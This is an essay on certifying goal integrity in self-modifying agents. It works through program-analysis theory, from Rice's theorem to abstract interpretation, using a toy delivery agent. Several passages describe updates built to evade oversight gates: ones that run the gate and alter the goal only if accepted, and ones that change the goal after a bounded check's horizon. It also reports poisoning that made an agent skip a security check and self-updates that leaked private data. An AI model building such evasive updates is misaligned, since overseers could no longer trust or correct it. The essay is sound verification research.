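# What sound but incomplete program analysis can certify about whether a self-modifying agent keeps its goal

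## What goal integrity means and what it is to certify it

Goal integrity means that an agent's goal survives a change to the agent. An agent here is a program that chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal. Many kinds of change can put the goal at risk, but the changes an agent makes to its own code are probably the hardest to supervise. Certifying goal integrity means establishing, before such a change takes effect, that the goal will survive it.

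The tools for this come from program analysis, the study of how to work out from a program's code what it can do. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can answer every such question for every program. Computer scientists can still build an analysis that never approves a bad change if they let it refuse some good ones.

Agents that rewrite themselves already exist. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built Python programs in which one part solves tasks, such as reviewing research papers, and another part edits the program's code, including its own. Over successive versions, the programs acquired a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. In the main experiments, the researchers fixed the evaluation and the rule for choosing which versions to build on, but they note that a fully self-referential system could change both. If an agent can edit the code that defines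 success, someone has to check how each edit affects that definition.

### The argument for goal preservation

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the best-known form of the idea that a self-improving system might lose its goal and would have reason to guard against losing it. He argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving systems would come to protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. The paper appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. Omohundro went through the reasoning in a talk that March and posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

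The argument is roughly that a change to a system's software affects everything the system does afterwards. A faster algorithm therefore helps for the whole future, and a change that subtly alters the goal does damage for just as long, as measured by the system's current goal. A system that can foresee this has reason to study itself closely before changing anything, and to write its goal down explicitly so that later versions have a record of what they are supposed to serve. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or at the suggestion of an arsonist.

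The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea "goal-content integrity". In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he reasoned that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. He restricted the claim to final goals, because an agent will routinely drop subgoals as it learns more. A delivery robot, for example, may stop trying to use the ring road but still aim to make its deliveries. Bostrom considered goal-content integrity more fundamental in a sense than survival, since software can copy itself and change bodies, and a particular copy may matter little as long as something still pursues the goal. Both writers allowed exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others can trust its commitments.

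These arguments concern an agent's motive to keep its goal, which doesn't guarantee that it will. Just as programmers write bugs despite having every reason to avoid them, an agent could misjudge an update's effect on its goal and install it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists "reliability", the question of how to make an agent that keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it, as a separate problem. Certification addresses that problem by examining the update itself, whatever the agent's reasons for proposing it.

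### A delivery agent and three updates

Most of the difficulties appear even in a very small agent that plans deliveries. Its goal is a trade-off between fuel use and punctuality.

```
w = 10

score(plan)   = plan.fuel_cost + w * plan.minutes_late
choose(plans) = the plan with the lowest score
```

The number `w` and the function `score` make up the objective module, the part of the program that stores the goal and scores plans by it. The function `choose` belongs to the planner. Suppose one plan costs 40 in fuel and arrives a minute late, and another costs 20 and arrives six minutes late. Their scores are 50 and 80, so the agent takes the first.

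The agent also reads outside messages, which are untrusted because anyone can send one, and it can replace its own planner. An update is a proposed replacement for some or all of the agent's code. Each of the following is a new planner, reduced to the relevant lines.

```
Update A:   d = the number in the latest message    # 0 to 5
            w = w + d
            w = w - d

Update B:   if the latest message contains "urgent":
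                w = 10
            else:
                w = 10

Update C:   choose(plans) = the first plan in the list
```

Update A is clumsy but harmless. The value of `w` may rise as high as 15 between the two lines, but the agent does no planning there, and `w` is back at 10 by the end. Update B is also harmless, since the test on the message doesn't affect the result. Update C never touches `w`, and the scoring function is still there, but the agent no longer uses it to choose a plan. If the plan that arrives six minutes late is first in the list, the agent now takes it.

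### Three strengths of the property

Whether C keeps the agent's goal depends on what "keeping the goal" means. There are at least three things it could mean, and for the delivery agent each has an exact statement:

- The stored goal is unchanged. Whatever the messages contain, `w` equals 10 after the update has run.
- Nothing unauthorised influences the stored goal. Any two sets of messages lead to the same final value of `w`.
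- The system's behaviour still pursues the goal. For every set of messages and every list of plans, the agent chooses a plan for which fuel cost plus 10 times minutes late is as low as possible.

In this agent the first condition implies the second, because if `w` is 10 after every message, its value does not depend on the message. The second does not imply the first, because an update that always sets `w` to 3 gives the messages no influence but still changes the goal. The second condition leaves room for legitimate revision. If the owners decide that punctuality deserves a weight of 12, a rule about who can change `w` lets them make that change, whereas the first condition would keep `w` at 10 permanently.

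The third condition does not imply the first either. If an update changed the unit of lateness to hours and stored `w` as 600, the agent would make the same choices as before with a different number in memory.

The first condition does not imply the third. Update C satisfies the first two and fails the third. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) makes a corresponding distinction in a general mathematical model of agents. In one kind of self-modification, the agent replaces its utility function. In the other, which includes Update C, it keeps its utility function but replaces its policy, the rule by which it picks actions.

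Everitt and colleagues also point out that, in the standard setting, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely the one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action is what the policy prescribes. For example, an agent that always takes the first plan in the list is optimal for the goal "take the first plan in the list". The third condition therefore has to name the original score, as the statement above does, rather than require only that the updated agent pursue some goal. For larger systems, someone must also decide how far from the best plan the condition allows the agent to fall, because a faster planner that occasionally settles for the second-best plan has arguably kept the goal.

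Experiments with language models suggest that the gap between stored goal and behaviour matters outside toy examples. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Across 54 runs, one of which lasted 101 rounds, values such as honesty, clarity and curiosity kept recurring in the prompts, although the wording changed. This is encouraging evidence about something like the first strength but little evidence about the third, since Stroganov measured the content of the prompts rather than the models' behaviour. The runs also began from an empty prompt, so the models had no assigned goal to preserve.

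In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour instead. They gave personal-assistant agents 48 sequences of tasks and let each agent update its standing instructions, memory or tools along the way. They paired each agent with one that could not update itself. No attacker was involved, and the updates mostly helped the agents complete tasks. Yet with all three language models tested, some updates led to later failures that the paired agents avoided, such as revealing more private information than a task required. The researchers deliberately searched for such failures, using safety tests that the paired agents passed. Their results therefore show that useful self-updates can cause this kind of harm, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

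*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports a case relevant to the second strength. Roesner and Kohno poisoned the benchmark tasks given to a hyperagent of the kind described earlier. The poisoned tasks led the self-editing part to add a permanent instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The poison reached the agent's standing instructions only through task data, much as a message might reach `w`.

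The three conditions don't cover whether the goal was good to begin with. Omohundro imagined a chess robot whose utility function is to maximize an internal count of games won. The robot can stop playing and increase the count directly. Its goal would still be intact in every sense above, though this isn't what its designers wanted.

### Gates, soundness and completeness

A gate is a procedure that decides whether to accept or refuse an update and always reaches an answer. A proof search that might run forever becomes a gate if it is made to stop after an hour and refuse the update when it has found no proof.

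Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, set this up in a form that carries over directly. A program is a finite text that a machine can execute. A trained model together with the code that runs it counts as one, since both come down to a finite string of bits. If p is the current program and q the proposed one, a gate is a computable function V(p, q) that always halts and returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "refuse". In practice it might be a test suite, a code analyser or a trained model that scores proposals. Moser and colleagues ask whether q is a strict improvement on p. With goal integrity in its place, the two central definitions become:

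- V is sound if, whenever V(p, q) = 1, the update from p to q keeps the property.
- V is complete if, whenever the update from p to q keeps the property, V(p, q) = 1.

A sound gate never issues a false certificate, which means it never accepts an update that breaks the property. A complete gate never refuses an update that keeps the property, a mistake called a false alarm.

Avoiding both is hard because all three strengths of goal integrity are semantic properties, which concern what a program does, whatever its text looks like. An example is whether `w` is 10 at the end for every possible message. A syntactic property concerns only the program's text, for instance whether it contains a line that assigns a value to `w`. Simple syntactic properties like this one are easy to check.

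A crude gate might check the easy kind of property in place of the hard kind and refuse any update whose text assigns to `w`. If assignment is the only way to change `w` in the agent's programming language, this gate is sound for the first strength. It refuses A and B, both false alarms, and accepts C. Accepting C is correct for the stored goal but is a false certificate for behaviour. The gate also refuses the update that switches to hours, which is correct if the stored number must not change but a false alarm if only behaviour matters. A claim that a gate is sound therefore needs to specify the property.

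Most gates now commonly used for self-improving systems are not claimed to be sound. Pu and colleagues cite work in which the scores used to decide acceptance rose while externally judged correctness fell.

Some of the technical literature swaps the meanings of "sound" and "complete". Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, uses "sound" as above, for an analysis that establishes only properties that hold. But in *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* (2023), a sound tool reports only real bugs, and a complete tool eventually reports any given bug. Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2018), in *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector*, note the same clash, since a tool whose reports are all true positives is called "complete" in static analysis and sometimes "sound" in testing.

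Smaragdakis, in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, attributes the confusion to differences in what tools claim. Any tool is sound if everything it claims is true. A verifier claims that a program has no bugs, so a sound verifier passes only bug-free programs and warns about every faulty one. Warning about every faulty program is called completeness in a bug finder, because a bug finder claims that a bug exists. A gate that accepts an update makes the same kind of claim as a verifier.

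Giving up the verifier's guarantee can be sensible for everyday bug finding. Gorogiannis and colleagues studied RacerD, a tool at Facebook that looks for data races, which are errors that arise when parts of a program use the same memory at the same time. RacerD can miss races, but developers had still fixed more than 2,500 races with its help. Two attempts to make it miss fewer produced so many false alarms that neither went into production. Developers can fix a missed race in an app later, but a missed change of goal may be harder to repair because the altered agent goes on to propose the next update. That is the reason to insist on soundness here despite the false alarms.

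A gate that refuses every update is sound because it accepts nothing, but it is useless to anyone who wants the agent to improve. We therefore also need to know how much a sound gate can accept. The crude gate does better than refusing everything, at least for the first strength, because it accepts any planner that leaves `w` alone. To accept B as well, a gate would have to prove that both branches end in the same value. To accept A, it would have to track that A subtracts the same number it added, without knowing what that number is. No analysis of `w` alone can justify refusing C, however sophisticated it is.

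## What Rice's theorem rules out, and what it leaves possible

The crude gate refuses every update that assigns to `w`. A better analysis could accept some of them, but Rice's theorem limits the improvement, because no gate can be both sound and complete for a property of what programs do. Henry Gordon Rice published the theorem in 1953, building on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will halt.

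### The theorem and its proof

For each input, a program either returns an output or runs forever, so it computes a partial function. A property of such functions is non-trivial if some programs compute functions that have it and others compute functions that don't. By Rice's theorem, if a property P is non-trivial, no algorithm that takes a program's text as input can always halt and correctly answer whether the program's function has P.

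The proof starts from the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm D could decide, for any program and input, whether the program halts. Then someone could write a program G that takes a program's text and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own text. G loops forever if D returns yes and halts if D returns no. When G runs on its own text, D's answer is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

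Now take a non-trivial property P and consider a program that never returns anything. Assume that its function lacks P. (If it has P, run the argument for the opposite property, since deciding one decides the other.) Because P is non-trivial, there is some program g whose function has it. To find out whether a program M halts on an input x, write this program:

```
T(y):   run M on x and discard the result
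        return g(y)
```

If M halts on x, T returns whatever g returns, so its function has P. If M doesn't halt, T never gets past its first line and its function lacks P. An algorithm that decided P would therefore decide halting, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem concerns inputs and outputs, while `w` sits in the agent's memory. The same trick still works. Here is a new planner for the delivery agent:

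```
Update H:   each time the agent plans:
                simulate one more step of M on x
                if M has halted:
                    w = 3
                choose the plan with the lowest score
```

If M never halts, the agent keeps choosing the right plans forever, but if M halts after a million steps, the agent's goal changes at the millionth round of planning. A gate that was sound and complete for the stored goal, or for behaviour, would therefore have to determine whether M halts. The same is true of a gate for untrusted influence if we replace the line `w = 3` with one that copies a number from the latest message.

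M can be a simple program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses one that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes. With that program as M, update H keeps the goal exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026, with no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so the update would pass every test of feasible length. A gate that accepted the update on sound grounds would have proved the conjecture.

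### What a run can and cannot settle

Some undecidable properties are harder than others. If H ever changes the goal, running it for long enough will show this, but no similar method shows that it never will.

Pérez-Acle sorts rules for programs by this difference. A property is confirmable if some algorithm eventually outputs yes for every program that has it and never for any other, though it may run forever on the others. Violations of "`w` never leaves 10" are confirmable because an algorithm can simulate the agent on all possible series of messages, a few more steps of each at a time, and output yes at the first value other than 10. If compliance were also confirmable, we could run both algorithms side by side on update H until one of them output yes, and we would know whether M halts. Since no algorithm can decide that for every M, compliance is not confirmable.

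"Computes the same function as before" is harder still, because neither sameness nor difference is confirmable. Suppose the old program returns 0 for every number n, and consider two replacements:

```
a(n):   simulate M on x for n steps
        if M has halted, loop forever
        otherwise return 0

b(n):   run M on x until it halts
        return 0
```

Program a computes the old function only if M never halts, because if M halts, a gives no answer for large n. Program b computes the old function only if M does halt. A method for confirming that a program computes the old function would therefore confirm that M never halts when applied to a, and a method for confirming that a program doesn't compute it would do the same when applied to b. Pérez-Acle uses these two programs to show the same thing about the rule that a program must answer every request. They also work for sameness with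 the old function because both return 0 whenever they answer.

The extra difficulty comes from programs that may never answer, since an observer can't tell a slow planner from one that will never respond. If both planners are certain to answer, a single list of plans on which they choose differently reveals the change. Sameness is then no harder to check than "never violates a rule", because running the planners can refute it but not confirm it. The same is true of the claim that untrusted messages don't influence `w`. Pérez-Acle proves that neither leaking nor keeping a secret can be confirmed when a program's output may never come. But if an update always finishes, two sets of messages that lead to different values of `w` are enough to show the influence. It is therefore useful to know that updates halt before checking whether the agent keeps its goal.

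### An update that defeats its gate

Rice's theorem says that every gate fails somewhere. Moser and colleagues build the update on which a given gate fails. In their version, a program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and it scores 0 otherwise. The gate V should accept exactly those updates that raise the score. Let the current program p output 0, and let the candidate q do the following on input 0:

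```
q:   compute V(p, q)
     if V accepts, output 0
     if V refuses, output 1
```

The candidate q needs its own text to run the gate V on itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about self-reference, guarantees that such a program exists. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement, so V is not sound. If V refuses q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete. The argument requires only that V always halts and that q can run it.

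For the delivery agent, the corresponding update runs the gate on its own code, sets `w` to 3 if the gate accepts, and otherwise leaves `w` unchanged. A sound gate has to refuse this update, and the refusal makes the update harmless. The refusal is therefore a false alarm, which the gate could avoid only by becoming unsound.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a fixed current program, this comes close to restating Rice's theorem. The construction adds an illustration of how a proposer might exploit an evaluator it can predict. It also extends to a task that seems easier, in which a searcher receives the code of a proposal generator and must return one improvement from the generator's list if the list contains any. The searcher doesn't have to judge every update and may miss all the other improvements.

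This is impossible too. Suppose the generator's first proposal is a program q that runs the searcher on this same generator, outputs 0 if the searcher picks q, and outputs 1 otherwise. All the other proposals are copies of p. If the searcher picks q, then q scores 0. If it doesn't, q is an improvement, so the searcher must return something, but only copies of p are left, and they are not improvements. The same argument works for goal integrity, except that the other proposals must be updates that break the goal, because a copy of the current agent would be an acceptable answer.

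Real gates are often random, hidden from the proposer, or dependent on what they have seen before. Moser and colleagues show that none of this helps:

- Suppose a gate flips coins, always halts, and errs with probability at most 1/3 on every update. Because it halts whatever the coins do, it has only finitely many possible runs on a given update. An ordinary program can work through them all and take the likelier verdict, which would always be right. Such a program cannot exist, so neither can the random gate.
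- Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to find the bad update, but the bad update still exists. Hiding is thus a defence against a particular attacker, and it weakens as accept and refuse decisions teach the proposer how the gate behaves.
- A gate with a memory is, in each state of that memory, an ordinary gate. Some update defeats it in that state.

The theorems don't cover a gate that uses input from a person, because such a gate is not a purely automatic procedure. They also don't establish how reliable the person would be.

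### What a time limit restores

The difficulty goes away if the property concerns only a fixed number of steps. Moser and colleagues define a bounded score, which is 1 if the program outputs 1 within T steps. Their searcher generates the first B proposals, with a step limit for generating each one, runs each for at most T steps, and returns the first whose bounded score is higher than the current program's. It always halts. If every proposal is generated within its step limit, the searcher also finds an improvement in the bounded score whenever there is one among the B proposals.

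The self-referential candidate is no longer a problem. It would have to run the searcher inside itself, but the searcher simulates candidates for up to T steps, so the candidate cannot finish within T steps and scores 0.

However, the guarantee covers only the bounded property. If the gate simulates 1,000 rounds of planning, it will accept an update that sets `w` to 3 in round 1,001. Moser and colleagues also construct a series of accepted updates in which the bounded score keeps rising while the true score falls.

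Even the bounded property can take a long time to check. Pérez-Acle considers a program that runs the checker on itself with budget T and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the verdict arrives early enough for the program to act on it within the budget, the verdict is wrong. So a checker that is always right needs T steps on this program, up to a constant factor, and in the worst case it is little faster than running the program in a sandbox for the whole period. A computer with m bits of memory has only 2^m states, so "never violates a rule" is decidable for it in principle, but by the same argument the check takes around 2^m steps in the worst case. A static analysis can be faster only if it sometimes returns no answer, and a gate turns those cases into refusals.

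### Why every proof-checking gate misses infinitely many good updates

One way to get soundness without a time limit on behaviour is to require a proof. The proposer submits the proof with the update as a certificate, and a checker that always halts verifies it. The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile, works this way. Any such gate, if sound, misses infinitely many good updates, as the following argument shows.

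Updates and certificates are finite texts, so a computer can go through all pairs of them in order of length, run the checker on each pair, and print the update whenever the certificate passes. It eventually prints every update the gate could accept, and since the gate is sound, all of these updates keep the goal.

Suppose the computer printed every update that keeps the goal. Then we could decide whether any program M halts on any input x. We would write the corresponding update H, start the printing procedure, and run M on x alongside it. If M halts, we would see it halt. If M never halts, H keeps the goal and would eventually be printed. Either way, we would get an answer, but Turing proved that no procedure can decide halting for every M and x. The gate therefore misses at least one update that keeps the goal.

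The gate misses infinitely many of the updates that keep the goal. If it missed only finitely many, someone could add them to the printing procedure as a fixed list. The enlarged procedure would then print exactly the updates that keep the goal, which is impossible, as just shown.

Moser and colleagues give this argument for their own score, where it works only if the current program is allowed to vary. If a single program is known to score 0, any improvement on it can be certified by the run in which the new program halts and outputs 1. For goal integrity, the argument holds even for one fixed delivery agent, because "the goal never changes" is a claim about endless behaviour, which no single run can establish.

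Pérez-Acle shows how to write a missed program for any sound checker. For the delivery agent, this is an update that searches for a certificate of itself and sets `w` to 3 if it finds one. If the gate had a valid certificate for this update, the update would find it and break the goal, so a sound gate has none. The search therefore never succeeds, and the update is harmless. The update is not much longer than the checker's code. We could add it to the accepted list as a special case, but the new gate would have a missed update of its own.

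These proofs show that a gate would lose infinitely many useful updates, but not what share of them it would lose. Their examples are deliberately contrived, and Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the obstruction arises in adversarial cases rather than typical ones.

### How far the impossibility claims reach

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue from these results that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle because of limits inherent in computing. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge pointed out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly,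 Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as subroutines, and CSER replies that engineers could build one that doesn't. I think this reply is right, but a self-modifying agent is a harder case than ordinary software because it may well propose code that nobody designed to be predictable. A gate can refuse such code. Updates A and B have easy proofs, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent the gate from accepting either.

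Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure can certify alignment over an unlimited range of inputs while being sound, complete and tractable. Tractable here means that the procedure's running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. The computational part of the argument applies Rice's theorem to systems that can carry out any computation, and known hardness results for neural networks to other systems. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so they fall into the second group and Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them. Any two of the three properties are attainable together, so a gate can stay sound and tractable by giving up completeness.

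The other part of Agarwal's argument is statistical. It is weaker against a gate that reads the update's code, because the proof assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by querying it. Agarwal's example is a classifier that outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, is above a threshold θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answers except on inputs between those numbers, so a verifier that tests only other inputs can't tell them apart. A verifier that can read θ can check directly whether it is at most 0.05.

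The most solid claim in Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) is that checking safety is coNP-complete for sufficiently expressive systems, which implies that no method decides every case quickly unless P = NP. Yao turns a logical formula into a system that misbehaves exactly on the inputs that make the formula false, so certifying the system is as hard as showing that the formula is always true. Yao defends the focus on the worst case by arguing that highly capable systems will seek out edge cases. That seems to me a good reason to insist on soundness, but it doesn't show that we need completeness, because a gate can refuse any system it can't verify in time.

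Two of Yao's other theorems fail as stated. In one, Yao claims that for any countable set of alignment techniques, where a technique turns one policy into another, some policy remains misaligned under all of them. A counterexample is the technique that discards its input policy and returns a fixed safe one, which would be useless in practice but aligns every policy. Yao's proof constructs a policy that behaves badly before the technique is applied, but does not show that the technique's output must also behave badly.

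According to the other theorem, for any system capable of catastrophic error and any alignment function that prevents it, verifying the function's success is undecidable. But only infinite families of questions can be undecidable. A single yes-or-no question about a single system has a fixed answer, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. We may not know which one, and a proof may be hard to find, but Rice's theorem doesn't imply that no proof exists.

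In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose building systems only from components and operations already proved to preserve the desired property, and requiring every system to halt. If a system always halts and takes inputs of L bits, a computer can check all 2^L inputs. This makes alignment decidable, but they acknowledge that checking every input is intractable at realistic input lengths.

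Knowing that a program always halts doesn't make its behavior decidable without the limit on input size. For example, a program could take a number n, simulate M on x for n steps, and give a forbidden output if M has halted by then. This program always halts, but deciding whether it ever gives the forbidden output means deciding whether M halts on x. Melo and colleagues also warn that an agent may run forever if an outer loop keeps calling its model, even if the model itself always halts. They suggest a global step counter to force the agent to stop.

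A gate could enforce halting by accepting only updates written in a language whose programs all halt. A reply in the online discussion *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* mentions Coq, whose type system enforces this. Coq avoids Turing's result the same way a sound gate avoids Rice's, by rejecting some programs that would have halted.

### Whether a changing system can stay certified

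Rice's theorem also applies to self-modification. Take a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor, and assume that what the successor computes depends only on what the original computes. Let P be a property of what programs compute. Suppose that at least one program has P but its successor doesn't, and that a program that never answers lacks P, as does its successor. Then whether a program and its successor either both have P or both lack it is a non-trivial property of what the program computes. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for every program.

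It is tempting to conclude that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can stay certified. But that doesn't follow. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs under such a rule, and a particular agent with a particular range of updates may still have a proof. Melo and colleagues describe a design that shows this. It passes a model's output through a fixed filter, which consults a judge, a program that approves or rejects an output for a given input. With a time limit added, it looks like this:

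```
filtered(i):   run the current model on i for at most T steps
               if it answers and judge(i, answer) approves,
                   return the answer
               otherwise return default(i)
```

Here `default(i)` is an answer that the judge is known to approve, and both `default` and the judge always halt, so the judge approves every output. The proof does not depend on the model. An agent could therefore replace its model every day, behave differently after each replacement, and remain certified indefinitely with respect to the judge.

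The condition is that updates may replace the model but not the filter, the judge or the default. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes a rule that breaks P somewhere, because swapping models inside the filter never breaks P. Confining updates to a fixed set of safe transformations is consistent with it for the same reason. In both cases, the agent can no longer improve the parts that are off limits.

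The filter's usefulness depends on how well the judge captures the goal and how much work it leaves to the model. For the delivery agent, the judge could check that the chosen plan has the lowest score with `w` at 10, which would catch update C. But the judge would have to score every plan on the list to check this. That is the planner's entire job, so a better planner would have nothing to contribute. The filter is more useful if planners can also invent plans. The original planner's choice can then serve as the default, and the judge can approve any plan that scores at least as well. New planners may improve on the original and can never do worse, though the agent has to keep running the original planner too.

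### Choosing which updates to judge

A gate doesn't need to admit every good update. Pérez-Acle separates the programs a gate must admit from those it may admit. A gate that always returns a decision can meet these requirements exactly when some decidable set contains every program it must admit and none that it must reject. The programs it may admit can be inside or outside the set.

Suppose the delivery agent's owners want to admit every planner that leaves `w` alone, as well as simple rearrangements like A and B. A gate for the stored goal could, like the crude gate, accept any update that never assigns to `w`. If an update assigns to `w` but has no loops or recursion and only adds and subtracts, the gate could follow each path through the code and accept the update if `w` is certain to end at 10 on every path. It would refuse everything else. This gate always halts, is sound for the stored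 goal, and accepts A and B. It still refuses a harmless update that adds 1 to `w` five times in a loop and then subtracts 5.

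## Over-approximating what an update can do: abstract interpretation

A gate cannot check every path through an update that contains a loop, because the loop may repeat any number of times. Abstract interpretation instead computes a single description that covers all the paths. The description may include things the update can never do, which makes it an over-approximation. If nothing in it breaks the goal, the update doesn't break the goal either. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) presented the method as a common framework for program analyses that had seemed unrelated.

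### Describing many states at once

A concrete state gives the exact value of every variable at one moment, for example `w` = 10 and `d` = 3. If `d` is a whole number, the delivery agent can be in any of six states when update A starts its arithmetic. Most programs have far too many states to list, so the analysis works with descriptions of sets of states. An abstract domain is the collection of descriptions the analysis can use. In the interval domain, a description gives each variable a range, such as [10, 10] for `w` and [0, 5] for `d`.

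Two maps connect the descriptions with sets of states:

- The abstraction map α takes a set of states to the tightest description that covers it.
- The concretisation map γ takes a description to the set of all states that fit it.

Miné's *Approximations* gives the example of a variable that can be 0, 1, 2 or 5. Its abstraction is [0, 5], whose concretisation is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. This includes 3 and 4, which the program never produces.

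The analysis also needs its own version of every operation in the programming language. Let f be the real operation, applied to a whole set of states, and let f# be the analysis's version, which turns one description into another. Then f# is sound if, for every description a,

```
f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a))
```

If a state fits the description a, the state that the real operation produces from it must fit f#(a). For example, doubling turns the interval [0, 1] into [0, 2]. This is sound even though [0, 2] includes 1, which is never twice a whole number. An analysis that returned [0, 1] would be unsound because it would miss the real result 2.

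If each operation is sound, any sequence of them is sound too, because every state one operation produces fits the description passed to the next. An analyser's designers therefore need to prove soundness only once per operation for it to hold for every program whose code doesn't change while it runs. A gate for the stored goal can accept an update whenever the final range of `w` is [10, 10].

### Why intervals accept B and refuse A

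For update A, the interval analysis goes as follows:

```
               range of w    range of d
at the start    [10, 10]       [0, 5]
w = w + d       [10, 15]       [0, 5]
w = w - d       [5, 15]        [0, 5]
```

After the addition, `w` is between 10 + 0 and 10 + 5. For the subtraction, the analysis takes the lowest `w` minus the highest `d`, which is 5, and the highest `w` minus the lowest `d`, which is 15. No real run produces either result. When `w` is 10 after the addition, `d` is 0, so the program never subtracts 5 from 10. The interval domain keeps separate ranges for `w` and `d`, so it cannot express that they rise together.

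The gate rejects A, which is a false alarm. The analysis is still sound, because the true result, 10, lies in [5, 15]. The domain can also represent that result exactly, as the interval [10, 10]. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes this kind of failure, in which an interval analysis cannot prove a property that an interval can express.

Update B contains a test, so the analysis has to cover both outcomes. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) gives the usual procedure. The analyser narrows the description to the states in which the test succeeds and analyses that branch, then does the same for the states in which the test fails. It combines the two results with a join, which for intervals is the smallest interval that contains both.

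The test in B checks whether a message contains "urgent". Ranges of numbers can't describe this, so the analysis starts both branches with nothing ruled out. Each branch sets `w` to 10, so their join is [10, 10] and the gate accepts B. If the second branch set `w` to 12, the join would be [10, 12], which includes 11 although neither branch produces it.

### Loops and widening

The gate at the end of the previous section refused a harmless update that uses a loop:

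```
Update L:   i = 0
            while i < 5:
                w = w + 1
                i = i + 1
            w = w - 5
```

To analyse a loop, the analysis needs an invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass and that every pass keeps true. It can start from the description before the loop, analyse the body, join the result with the previous description, and repeat until nothing changes. For L, this would never end, because the range of `w` at the top of the loop would grow from [10, 10] to [10, 11], then [10, 12] and so on. The real loop stops after five passes, but its test limits `i`, and intervals can't relate `i` to `w`.

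Widening replaces the repeated join with an operation that overshoots. The simplest rule for intervals is to set a bound to infinity once it has moved. This can happen only once per bound, so the analysis must finish. After one pass through L, both upper bounds have moved, so the ranges become [10, ∞) for `w` and [0, ∞) for `i`. Another pass produces nothing outside these ranges, so they are an invariant.

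The analysis can then recover some of the lost precision by running the body again from the invariant, a step called narrowing. Since the body runs only when `i` is below 5, `i` can't exceed 5 at the top of the loop, and its range shrinks to [0, 5]. The range of `w` doesn't shrink, and after the final subtraction it is [5, ∞), so the gate rejects L.

More careful widening wouldn't help. Suppose the analysis used the range 10 to 15 for `w` at the top of the loop. This range is correct, but it allows the state with `w` = 15 and `i` = 0, and the next pass then raises `w` to 16. The range is therefore not an invariant in the interval domain, and the same is true for any other finite upper limit on `w`.

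### Tracking differences with octagons

Both false alarms go away if the domain can relate two variables. *The Octagon Abstract Domain* (Miné, 2006) builds descriptions from constraints of the form ±X ± Y ≤ c, where X and Y are variables and c is a number. With two variables, these constraints enclose a shape with at most eight sides. Two of them, `w - d` ≤ 10 and `d - w` ≤ −10, together express the equation `w - d` = 10.

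In update A, `w - d` is 10 after the addition, whatever the message. The next line assigns `w - d` to `w`. The most precise analysis in the octagon domain therefore proves that `w` is 10, and a gate that uses this analysis accepts A.

Whether a tool gets this result depends on its rule for assignments, and Miné gives several. The most precise rule converts the octagon into a polyhedron, which can relate any number of variables, performs the assignment there and converts the result back. It proves `w` = 10 but can take exponential time, and Miné used it for tests and experiments rather than for real analyses. The faster rule derives `w - d` = 10 after the first line of A, but it evaluates the second line using only the separate ranges of `w` and `d`, so it again gives `w` the range [5, 15].

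Miné notes that designers can always add rules for particular kinds of expression. One such rule would be enough for A. When a program subtracts one variable from another, the analysis would take the bounds on the result from the octagon's constraint on their difference. The rule is sound because that constraint covers every possible value of the difference.

Update L needs no special rule, because Miné's ordinary rules handle adding or subtracting a constant exactly. Before the loop, `w - i` is 10. Each pass adds 1 to both variables, so the difference stays the same and widening keeps the constraint. When the loop ends, `i` is 5, so `w` must be 15, and subtracting 5 brings `w` back to 10.

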